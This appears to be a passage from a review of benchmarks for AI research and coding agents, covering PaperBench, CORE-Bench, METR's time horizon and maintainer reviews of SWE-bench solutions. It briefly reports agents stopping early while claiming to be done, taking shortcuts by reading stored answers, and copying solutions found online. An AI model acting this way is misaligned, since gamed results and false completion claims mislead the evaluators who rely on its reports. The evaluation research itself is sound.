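Agent B gets 75% without reproducing the paper's main claim. Its code may contain a subtle bug, or the agent may have found that the claim does not hold. The score is the same either way because the rubric uses the published result as the correct answer.

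The percentages also depend on the weights. The main claim is worth 18.75% of the total, because it makes up three quarters of a branch worth two eighths. If the results had a weight of 8 instead of 2, agent A would have scored 29% and agent B 43% for the same work. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their rubrics would be just as valid. Comparing two agents on the same rubric is therefore safer than interpreting a score of 50% on its own, although even the order of the agents can change with the weights if one is better at code and the other at results.

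### A language model as grader

Human experts needed tens of hours to grade one submission, so Starace and colleagues built an automatic judge from a language model, o3-mini. The judge grades one leaf of the rubric at a time. It reads the paper, the addendum, the neighbouring requirements and the relevant files, then explains its reasoning and gives a 1 or a 0. If the submission is too long, the judge first ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten. Grading one submission this way costs about $66, compared with an estimated $1,200 for a human working 12 hours at $100 an hour.

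To check the judge, the researchers took partial replications of five papers, graded every leaf by hand and compared the judge's grades with their own. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's passes that the humans also passed) with recall (the share of the humans' passes that the judge found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The o3-mini judge scored 0.83 on average, compared with 0.49 for random grading and 1 for perfect agreement. A judge built on o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830 per paper.

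The PaperBench judge's F1 of 0.83 is hard to interpret without knowing how well two experts would agree. *PRBench* (2025), which uses expert-written rubrics for professional reasoning, found an F1 of 0.81 between two experts and about 0.80 between its better judge models and the experts. If graders of replications disagree about as often, the PaperBench judge may be close to the best that this kind of grading allows. Grading each leaf of the rubric as pass or fail probably helps the judge agree with people. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, found that agreement between people and judge models rose by about 20 percentage points when it replaced three grades with two.

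The judge's accuracy varies by type of leaf, with an F1 of 0.94 for results, 0.82 for execution and 0.72 for code. People also find it difficult to judge whether code is correct without running it. Agents earn most of their points on code leaves, where the judge is least accurate.

Averaging over hundreds of leaves removes much of the judge's random error but not its systematic error. Suppose all leaves count equally, and the judge wrongly passes 10% of the unmet requirements and wrongly fails 10% of the met ones. A submission that deserves 20% would then get 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.1, or 26%, and one that deserves 70% would get 66%. These scores would understate the gap between a weak agent and a strong one, even though the judge was equally accurate on both.

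Changing the judge can also change the scores. In *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which covers replication in the social sciences, grades from GPT-4o and GPT-5 correlated at only 0.403. The five replications used to check the PaperBench judge came from people who had no reason to fool it, and Starace and colleagues call for tests with submissions designed to deceive.

### What the rubric costs, and a cheaper version

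Running an o1 agent on one paper for 12 hours cost about $400, so one attempt at all 20 papers cost about $8,000, plus about $1,300 for grading. Each rubric took many tens of expert hours to write, and the researchers found it hard to train other people to write them. Models such as o1 were good at summarising papers but could not produce a reliable rubric from start to finish.

A cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, grades only the code leaves and never runs the script. This removes the need for a graphics processor and cuts the cost of grading to about $10 per paper. However, o1's Code-Dev scores have a correlation of only 0.48 with its full PaperBench scores. A Code-Dev score measures whether a judge thinks the code looks right, which only loosely predicts whether the code would have produced the results.

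### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Starace and colleagues reported results for six models, each of which attempted every paper three times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 21.0%, followed by o1 with 13.2%, and the other four scored 6% or less. Most of the models stopped early, claiming they had finished or had hit a problem they could not solve. The researchers then tried a scaffold that prevented agents from stopping before time ran out. With this scaffold, o1's score rose to 24.4% and Claude's fell to 16.1%.

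The human baseline came from eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning. They worked part-time on four of the papers, with three independent attempts at each, and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. On three of the papers, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, while o1 scored 26.6%. This comparison somewhat favors the humans, because it uses the best of three human attempts but averages o1's runs. As on RE-Bench, the agent led at first, but people gained more from additional time. Most of o1's progress came in the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about 24 hours.

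The rubric shows where the points came from:

| Attempt | Total | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, prevented from stopping early | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1, the same with 36 hours | 26.0% | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Best human attempts (three papers) | 41.4% | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

This breakdown is more informative than the totals. The agents wrote plausible code but barely ran it. Their final scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes of the 12 hours allowed. Claude got nearly all of its 21.0% from code leaves, so those leaves must carry more than half of the weight on average. Even the best human attempts scored only 8.9% on results, so their 41.4% total does not mean that they reproduced two fifths of the findings.

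The highest achievable score is unknown. The original authors' code is often incomplete or buggy, and Starace and colleagues would not expect it to score 100%.

More recent scores on all 20 papers are higher, but not by much. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 29.5% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 33.7% for GLM-5 in the paper's own system, AiScientist. AiScientist splits the work among several specialised agents that keep plans, logs and results in shared files. GLM-5 scored 22.6% with the basic PaperBench scaffold, so switching to AiScientist added about 11 points.

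These figures are not directly comparable with those of 2025, because Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the judge, a different graphics processor and a 24-hour limit. If GPT-5.4 is a stricter judge than o3-mini, real progress may be larger than the rise from 21.0% suggests. It may also be smaller, because the papers and most of the authors' code have been online since 2024 and newer models may have been trained on them, which a blacklist cannot prevent. The 41.4% human figure is not enough to tell whether these systems have caught up with people, because it covers only three papers and comes from the earlier judge.

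OpenAI lists PaperBench among the AI self-improvement tests in the system card (safety document) for GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI used a subset of ten papers. Scores vary so much between papers that a subset's average can be very different from the full benchmark's. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored 57% on one paper and 1.5% on another.

### CORE-Bench, where the code comes with the paper

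*CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether an agent can get an existing experiment working, a narrower skill than building one from a description, as PaperBench requires. Its 270 tasks come from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. On the hardest level, the agent receives the paper's code and data with a README file, but no instructions for running them. It has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as the value of a particular metric. A program compares the answers with known ones, so no judge is needed.

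Exact answers make grading easy but don't guarantee that it is valid. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the logs of strong agents on the 45 hardest tasks. They found 15 task errors, including wrong stored answers, and 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing file without running anything. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these problems. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100% and the next four scored 97.4%.

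The scaffold mattered here too. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex but 51.3% in the benchmark's own scaffold, which is a reason for caution about older results. For example, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded 26.7% for GPT-5 with the benchmark's own scaffold on the uncorrected tasks, while Nadgir and colleagues measured 84.6% for GPT-5 in Codex on the corrected ones.

A score near 100% on CORE-Bench overstates how well agents would handle an arbitrary paper. The benchmark takes its papers from Code Ocean, a site that packages code with everything needed to run it, and its designers used only papers whose results they could reproduce. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this selection and notes that in some fields more than half of attempts to reproduce results fail even with the original code and data.

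*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) applies the PaperBench approach to other sciences. Like PaperBench, it reruns each submission on a clean system and grades it with a hidden rubric, to test whether an agent can develop a valid procedure and not just recover a number.

### How far replication stands for research skill

Replicating a paper from scratch requires several of the activities that Owen's interviewees described, including studying someone else's work, filling in details that the text omits, turning a description into working code, running experiments and finding out why they fail. Researchers do this whenever they compare a new idea with an earlier method that has no usable code. An agent that did it reliably would let a laboratory test many more published ideas, even if the agent had no ideas of its own. PaperBench is therefore good evidence about implementation if readers look at the execution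 and result leaves as well as the total score.

PaperBench is much weaker evidence of an agent's ability to analyse results. The agent has the paper, so it knows roughly what each experiment should show. If its numbers differ, it can assume its code is wrong and keep debugging until they match. A researcher who gets a surprising number in a new experiment has to decide whether it is a bug or a discovery. PaperBench hardly tests that judgement, and it penalises an agent that correctly concludes that a published result does not hold.

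Like RE-Bench and the other benchmarks above, PaperBench does not test the ability to choose a research question. *NatureBench* (2026) says that benchmarks built from papers, including PaperBench, target work such as reading, reproducing or rediscovering known findings.

The rubric is also possible only because the result is known. After a project, an author can list hundreds of precise requirements because the experiments are over and the failed directions have been dropped, but nobody could have written most of those requirements at the start. Graders of new research need some other standard, such as the opinion of specialists who have worked on the same unpublished question.

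## METR's time horizon and difficulty counted in human working time

RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench each score agents in their own unit, and nobody can convert MLE-bench's medal rate into PaperBench's share of rubric requirements met. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues proposed human working time as a common unit for different kinds of tasks. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

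Human working time can measure the difficulty of almost any task that people can finish, from choosing the right file to training a model. Evaluators can therefore put a two-second task and a two-day task on the same scale, and extend the scale by adding longer tasks. A duration also makes sense to people who have never seen the tasks, unlike a normalised score of 0.8.

The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. This holds on average for METR's tasks, but not everywhere. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note by Thomas Kwa for METR (2026), gives the example of SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. The price of a job should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate, and Kwa does not know why.

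### From timed attempts to a curve

The 2025 paper used 170 tasks from three sets. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) contributed 66 single-step tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) contributed 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people from about a minute to 30 hours. In one of the easiest groups, the agent looks up simple facts on Wikipedia. The other seven tasks are the RE-Bench environments, scored as pass or fail.

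METR included SWAA, a set of very short tasks, to measure early models. GPT-2 could do almost nothing that takes a person several minutes, so METR could hardly have placed it on the scale without such tasks. Kwa concedes that SWAA is of lower quality than some existing easy benchmarks, but argues that the long-run trend changes little whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals to attempt it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and work as quickly as they can. METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as (1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) = 2 hours, while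 the ordinary average would be 2.3 hours. The geometric mean gives less weight to very slow attempts, and Kwa estimates that using the ordinary average would lengthen METR's times by about 25%.

To test the model, METR's staff then choose a scaffold using a small development set of tasks, fix faults unrelated to the model's ability, and run the agent six times on each task in the main set. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several people review those runs. The process takes at least one or two weeks.

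The result is a list of passes and failures, each with a human time attached. METR fits a logistic curve to it, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success for any task length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For each model, the fit finds the values of h and b that make its observed passes and failures most probable. Because the formula uses base-2 logarithms, each doubling of task length has the same effect on the odds of success.

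Suppose the fit gives h = 2 hours and b = 0.6. For an 8-hour task, log2 h is 1 and log2 t is 3:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6 × (1 − 3))) = 1 / (1 + exp(1.2)) = 0.23

The table compares this model with one that has the same 50% horizon but a steeper curve.

| Human time for the task | Success with b = 0.6 | Success with b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 97% |
| 30 minutes | 77% | 92% |
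| 1 hour | 65% | 77% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 23% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 8% |

Both models would appear at the same height on METR's best-known graph, although the second is far more reliable on short tasks and much weaker on long ones.

The horizon at any other success rate p follows by solving the formula for t:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(0.693/b)

With h = 120 minutes, b = 0.6 and p = 0.8, this gives 120 × 0.25^1.155, or about 24 minutes. The model with the steeper curve has an 80% horizon of about 54 minutes.

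### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, measured in human working time, rather than how long an agent can work alone. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent might finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes, or run all night on a harder one and fail.

A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every task near the model's time horizon. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who repeats one kind of task may therefore see an agent succeed nearly every time or hardly ever.

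METR also requires each task to be a single piece of work, such as debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems does not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour.

Horizons also differ greatly between fields. METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. Kwa estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The software figures are the relevant ones for AI R&D, but they cover only the parts of research that resemble METR's tasks.

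### Published values from 2025 to 2026

The original paper found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 HCAST tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228, and changed the definition or human working time of 53 others. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then retested 14 models.

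| Model | Original suite (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | 95% interval for 1.1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

Older models' time horizons fell and newer models' rose, so progress looked faster. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 when measured since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 when measured since 2024. METR attributes most of the change to the tasks. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural consequence of changing the pool without a rigid selection rule. The horizon therefore depends more on the choice of tasks than readers might expect from a measurement in units of time. Another reasonable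 collection of tasks would have given different values and a different rate of growth.

The software used to run the model also affects its measured horizon. METR moved its tests from Vivaria, its own evaluation system, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the original tasks, the move alone changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 to 164 minutes and GPT-4o's from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. These differences are well within the confidence intervals, but they are larger than many of the gaps between competing models that get attention when METR publishes a new value.

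The fit also contained a mistake. *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, by Alexander Barry for METR (2026), explains that until March 2026 METR's program used a penalised regression, which includes an extra term, instead of finding the most probable h and b. Correcting this lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, so the table's figures for the newest models are somewhat too high.

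New models soon reached the limit of what the revised suite could measure reliably. With the corrected fit, METR puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, twice the value that Lee gives for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. This progress was faster than Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had expected. In January she had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, as she writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable on the current tasks.

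METR responded with a harder set of tasks, TH2. Using these tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months. The November update also includes open-ended tasks that call for judgement. Models remain weaker at these than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

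### How wide the intervals are

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeating the analysis on new samples drawn from the existing data. It first draws task families (groups of tasks with the same basic structure), then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. It refits the curve to each sample and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. Drawing families first is important because a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so ten similar tasks provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones.

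The 95% interval for a model's time horizon is narrow when the suite contains many tasks shorter than the horizon and many longer. Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks were left to show where its abilities ended. Its interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of more than twelve. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, an increase that large would take about 13 months.

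Adding long tasks narrows the interval. For Claude Opus 4.5, its upper end was 4.4 times the central estimate on the original suite and 2.3 times on Time Horizon 1.1. Even then, Kwa, in a note for METR, advises against treating a model that scores 10% or 20% above the previous best as meaningfully different from it. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

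*How to game the METR plot* makes a related complaint about the 2025 results. Most of that year's frontier progress was between horizons of one and four hours, a range in which the original suite had only 14 tasks. The curve uses all the tasks, so a 2025 model's horizon does not depend on those 14 alone, but the tasks near the 50% point affect it most. A developer whose training data happened to cover three or four of them could have gained noticeably. This is a good reason to ignore small differences between individual models, but a weaker reason to doubt the trend over several years, during which the horizon grew from seconds to hours.

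### Tasks that nobody has timed

METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more. It estimated the times for the other 26, either from experts' judgments of how long the work would take or from the times of people checking the task for faults. Timing people on tasks this long is expensive, and failed attempts give no usable time. The top of the scale, where the newest models are, therefore depends mostly on estimates.

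Kwa argues that errors in the human time estimates matter little for the overall trend. When METR added random errors to the human times, its results hardly changed. The longest tasks take roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so an error of a factor of two is small in comparison. If METR overestimated the length of every task by the same factor, all horizons would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same.

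The argument does not work for errors that affect only the long tasks. In the table, GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 6.5 doublings in 32 months, or one every 4.9 months. If METR had estimated the long tasks at twice their true length, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be closer to 160 minutes. That would mean 5.5 doublings in the same period, or one every 5.8 months. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that such an error could make METR misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

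METR's intervals do not account for systematic error in experts' time estimates. They show how much the result would vary with another sample of similar tasks, but if experts consistently overestimate long projects, every sample contains the same error. TH2 can test stronger models, but Newsroom America reports that the added tasks have estimated human times far beyond those in the original suite. Forecasts of AI progress that use the November doubling time therefore depend on how well experts can guess the length of work that few people have done under test conditions.

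### Whose working time counts

In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects to the human times that METR did measure. The HCAST team recruited 140 people, mainly through the professional networks of METR's employees, and they made 563 attempts. The 2025 paper used 286 successful attempts on 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. Witkin argues that nobody can generalise from so few people, drawn from one social circle, to software engineers as a whole.

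He also objects to paying them by the hour, because slow workers earn more. But METR also rewarded speed. People received $50 to $100 an hour, plus a bonus for success worth half their hourly rate times the average time on the task. Whoever finished fastest received a further bonus worth the full rate times that average. For an engineer on $80 an hour and a task that takes four hours on average, working an extra hour brings in $80, while finishing first brings in $320. Taking the extra hour would therefore lose money if it cut the engineer's chance of being fastest by more than 25 percentage points. Someone who already expects to finish behind the others has no such reason to hurry, so the bonuses weaken the incentive Witkin describes without removing it.

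The small sample makes individual task times noisy, but METR needs a consistent measure of difficulty, not the time an average engineer takes. A group that is uniformly faster or slower than other engineers shifts every horizon by the same proportion. Witkin's criticism is stronger against the absolute values. A reader told that a model can do "twelve-hour tasks" will imagine twelve hours of an ordinary professional's work, and Kwa himself says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors.

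Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect, making the measured times too short. Suppose two people finish a task in 4 and 6 hours, and a third gives up after 10. METR would record the geometric mean of the two successes, 4.9 hours. If the third person would have finished after 12 hours, the geometric mean of all three would be 6.6 hours. Kwa says METR ignored failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, but he accepts that counting them would lengthen the measured times.

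Familiarity with the work probably matters more than either problem. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as employees. If the same were true at an AI company, an employee would need only 7 to 24 minutes to do what takes a contractor two hours. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours.

This ratio is not a suitable correction for the horizons themselves, because METR designed its tasks to need little background knowledge, and an insider would have a much smaller advantage on them than on a repair to a familiar codebase. The ratio matters when someone uses a horizon to predict how an agent will perform inside a company. Part of an employee's speed comes from knowing why the code looks as it does and which ideas colleagues have already tried, and an agent starts without that knowledge unless someone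 writes it down.

### Clean tasks and messy work

Witkin's other main objection is that METR's tasks differ from real ones. He quotes five differences that the 2025 paper acknowledges. A program can score every METR task, and the agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with other agents. The agent seldom has to use a limited resource sparingly, a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and the environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it. A large training run on a shared computing cluster differs from METR's tasks in nearly all of these ways.

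The messiness ratings described earlier were meant to measure how much such differences matter. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks that take a person at least a minute. Witkin thinks this should have been the paper's main result, because the messier tasks are closer to what engineers do.

METR's reply relies on the trend, which was similar for messier and cleaner tasks. That is evidence against the idea that AI systems were getting better only at tidy problems. However, the 30% figure and the trend both come from models released by early 2025, and even the messier half consists of self-contained tasks that a program can score. The analysis therefore compares clean tests only with slightly less clean ones, and it leaves open whether the same trend holds in a research project where the goal changes halfway through.

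Evidence from company work suggests the gap is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in which agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026.

Automatic scoring can also lead to tasks that overstate an agent's real-world performance, and this effect may grow with time. Any task that a program can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. AI companies train their models extensively on such tasks, so an agent can be better at the type of task METR uses than at its work in general, even if it has never seen METR's tasks. According to METR's January note, an evaluator who wants tasks that do not overstate real-world performance at all must build more realistic ones than the companies use in training, which is hard.

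Some of the tasks may also have been in the models' training data. Witkin notes that about 34% of the full HCAST collection has public solutions. He matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the 2025 paper to the collection's own ratings of how exposed each family is to this risk. Of those 35, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public task descriptions without solutions. If models had memorised some answers, their measured horizons would be too long, and the trend would be too steep if newer models had memorised more. Witkin's count shows that models could have memorised answers, but not how often they recalled a solution instead of working it out.

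### Why half the time

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that the graph shows little about reliability, which he considers the key problem with generative AI. He was responding to alarm over the result for Claude Mythos Preview. Commentators had said that the model broke the graph because METR had run out of hard tasks. Marcus replied that this is true only at a 50% success rate, and that the same tasks leave plenty of room at 80% or 95%.

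METR publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate. With b = 0.6, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours. METR has many more tasks of that length, and more of them have measured human times. Marcus is therefore right that a stricter success threshold would keep the suite useful for longer.

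The 80% horizon depends on the model's results at all task lengths, because the fitted curve has only two parameters. If a new model begins to solve a few very long tasks, the curve may become flatter and so predict more failures on short tasks. The 80% horizon can then fall even though the model did no worse on the short tasks. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve but says METR has too few tasks to fit one.

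METR cannot reliably measure horizons at much higher success rates. For the model with h = 2 hours and b = 0.6, the formula gives a 99% horizon of 36 seconds, but no careful evaluator would trust that figure. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than METR has in total. Almost none of those tasks could be faulty, because if 2% had broken scoring programs, no model could pass more than 98% of them, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend as those at 50% and 80%, but it has not measured them, and Marcus's doubt on this point remains unresolved.

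How much reliability matters depends on the cost of checking. Suppose an engineer gives the model with the two-hour horizon a task that would take the engineer four hours. It succeeds 35% of the time. If checking the result takes half an hour, and the engineer does the whole task by hand after a failure, the expected human time is:

0.5 + 0.65 × 4 = 3.1 hours

The engineer saves almost an hour on average, even though the agent usually fails. If checking takes two hours, the expected time rises to 4.6 hours and the agent slows the work down. Checking a training script against a clear speed target may take a minute, while checking an analysis of why an experiment failed may take nearly as long as doing the analysis.

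An evaluator cannot convert a time horizon directly into a share of a job or an increase in research speed. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work people can hand over, because an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. To estimate the gain, an evaluator would need detailed records, such as screen recordings or code editor logs, showing how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking output and doing the remaining work themselves.

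## Automatic scores checked against expert review

Computer programs grade the work in RE-Bench and in most of the tasks behind METR's time horizon. These programs can accept work that an expert would reject, and the reverse. METR and OpenAI have both measured how often this happens by asking engineers to review work or tasks that have automatic tests. Their studies cover ordinary software engineering, where projects have automatic tests and people who decide whether new code is good enough. Researchers write and repair a lot of code, so the results also apply to part of AI R&D.

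### Code that works but isn't ready to use

In August 2025, METR compared algorithmic scoring, in which a program runs tests, with holistic scoring, in which a person judges the whole piece of work. It chose 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js (a JavaScript library) and 3 from hypothesis (a Python testing tool). The projects' maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours per task, averaging 1.3 hours. Whoever originally solved each task had also written tests for it.

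An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing these tests and passed them in 38% of runs (95% interval of ±19 percentage points). METR excluded several runs in which the agent found the original human solution online.

METR's staff then picked one run per task at random and reviewed 15 of the 18 runs, as they lacked time for the rest. They judged whether a maintainer could merge each solution (add it to the project) without substantial extra work. None of the 15 met this standard, including the four that had passed every test.

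| Defect | Solutions that failed the tests (11) | Solutions that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests supplied with the code | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of the 9 that needed it | 3 |
| Formatting or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read or maintain | 7 | 2 |

The tests separated working code from broken code fairly well, but passing and failing solutions were similar on the other four defects. One task was to write a function that cuts text without splitting emoji and similar characters. The agent's code passed all the tests and did the same job as the human version, but it was longer, didn't use a helper function that the project already had, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that fixing it would take 15 minutes.

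The estimated repair time averaged 26 minutes for the four passing solutions, about a third of the time maintainers had needed for a whole task, and 42 minutes for all 15. The agent could therefore be useful even though it never finished the job, which a holistic score of 0% does not show. A test score of 38%, in turn, leaves out the defects. METR calls the repair times very rough because its reviewers had not written the original code.

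Four passing solutions is also a small sample. If half of all test-passing solutions were ready to merge, there would still be about a 6% chance that four random ones all failed review. Both projects have higher standards for documentation and testing than many other projects. METR also spent only a few hours improving the agent's instructions. METR notes that each defect might be easy to fix, for example by telling the agent that it forgot the documentation. But every solution had at least three of the five defects, so fixing only one would not have made any of them ready to merge.

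### Maintainers review SWE-bench solutions

METR (2026) ran a larger comparison with actual maintainers in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. METR published the comparison in *Notes*, its series for rough updates.

The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem began as an issue (a bug report or request) that the project has since resolved. The agent gets the issue text and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests then check whether the agent's code resolves the issue without breaking anything else.

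METR had four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 solutions to 95 problems by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of these solutions had passed the tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each solution. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, because the agents hadn't been told to write any. This favored the agents, since all four passing solutions in the 2025 study had lacked adequate tests of their own.

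Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. They rated the human solutions as 90% of the way to being ready on average, which suggests that many of the rejections came down to personal judgement about final details. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by the human rate:

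adjusted merge rate = share of solutions accepted / 0.68

A model with 34% of its solutions accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic ones after this adjustment, and 35 points below without it. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

The adjustment is correct only if maintainers never accept a bad solution by mistake. Suppose they accept 68% of good solutions and 10% of bad ones. If g is the share of good solutions, an acceptance rate of 34% means that:

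0.68g + 0.10(1 − g) = 0.34

This gives g = 0.41, so the adjusted rate of 50% would be too high. The agents' adjusted rates could instead be too low if maintainers recognised code that was already in their project and accepted it more readily, because 68% would then overstate how lenient they were.

The reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to code that broke something else or did not fix the issue. These reasons also differed between models in ways the tests missed. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar numbers of test-passing solutions in the sample (60, 61 and 63), but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

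METR finds that someone who reads a 60% benchmark score as "resolves 60% of issues" will expect too much, not that agents cannot write code that maintainers would merge. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. Better prompts might remove many of the style problems. The reviews also differed from normal practice, because the issues were old and the maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks.

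It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Automatic scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

### What stricter scoring does to a time horizon

METR also fitted its time-horizon curve to both sets of scores, using the benchmark's own estimates of how long each problem takes a person.

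| Model | 50% horizon, scored by tests | 50% horizon, scored by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR estimates the overstatement at roughly sevenfold for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from about twofold to about twentyfold for the other models in the table.

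A moderate drop in success can produce such large factors because success declines slowly as tasks get longer. Take the earlier example of a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope b of 0.6. Suppose stricter scoring cuts its success on two-hour tasks from 50% to 25% and leaves the slope unchanged. The odds of success fall to a third of what they were, and the new horizon is:

120 / 2^(ln 3 / 0.6) = 34 minutes

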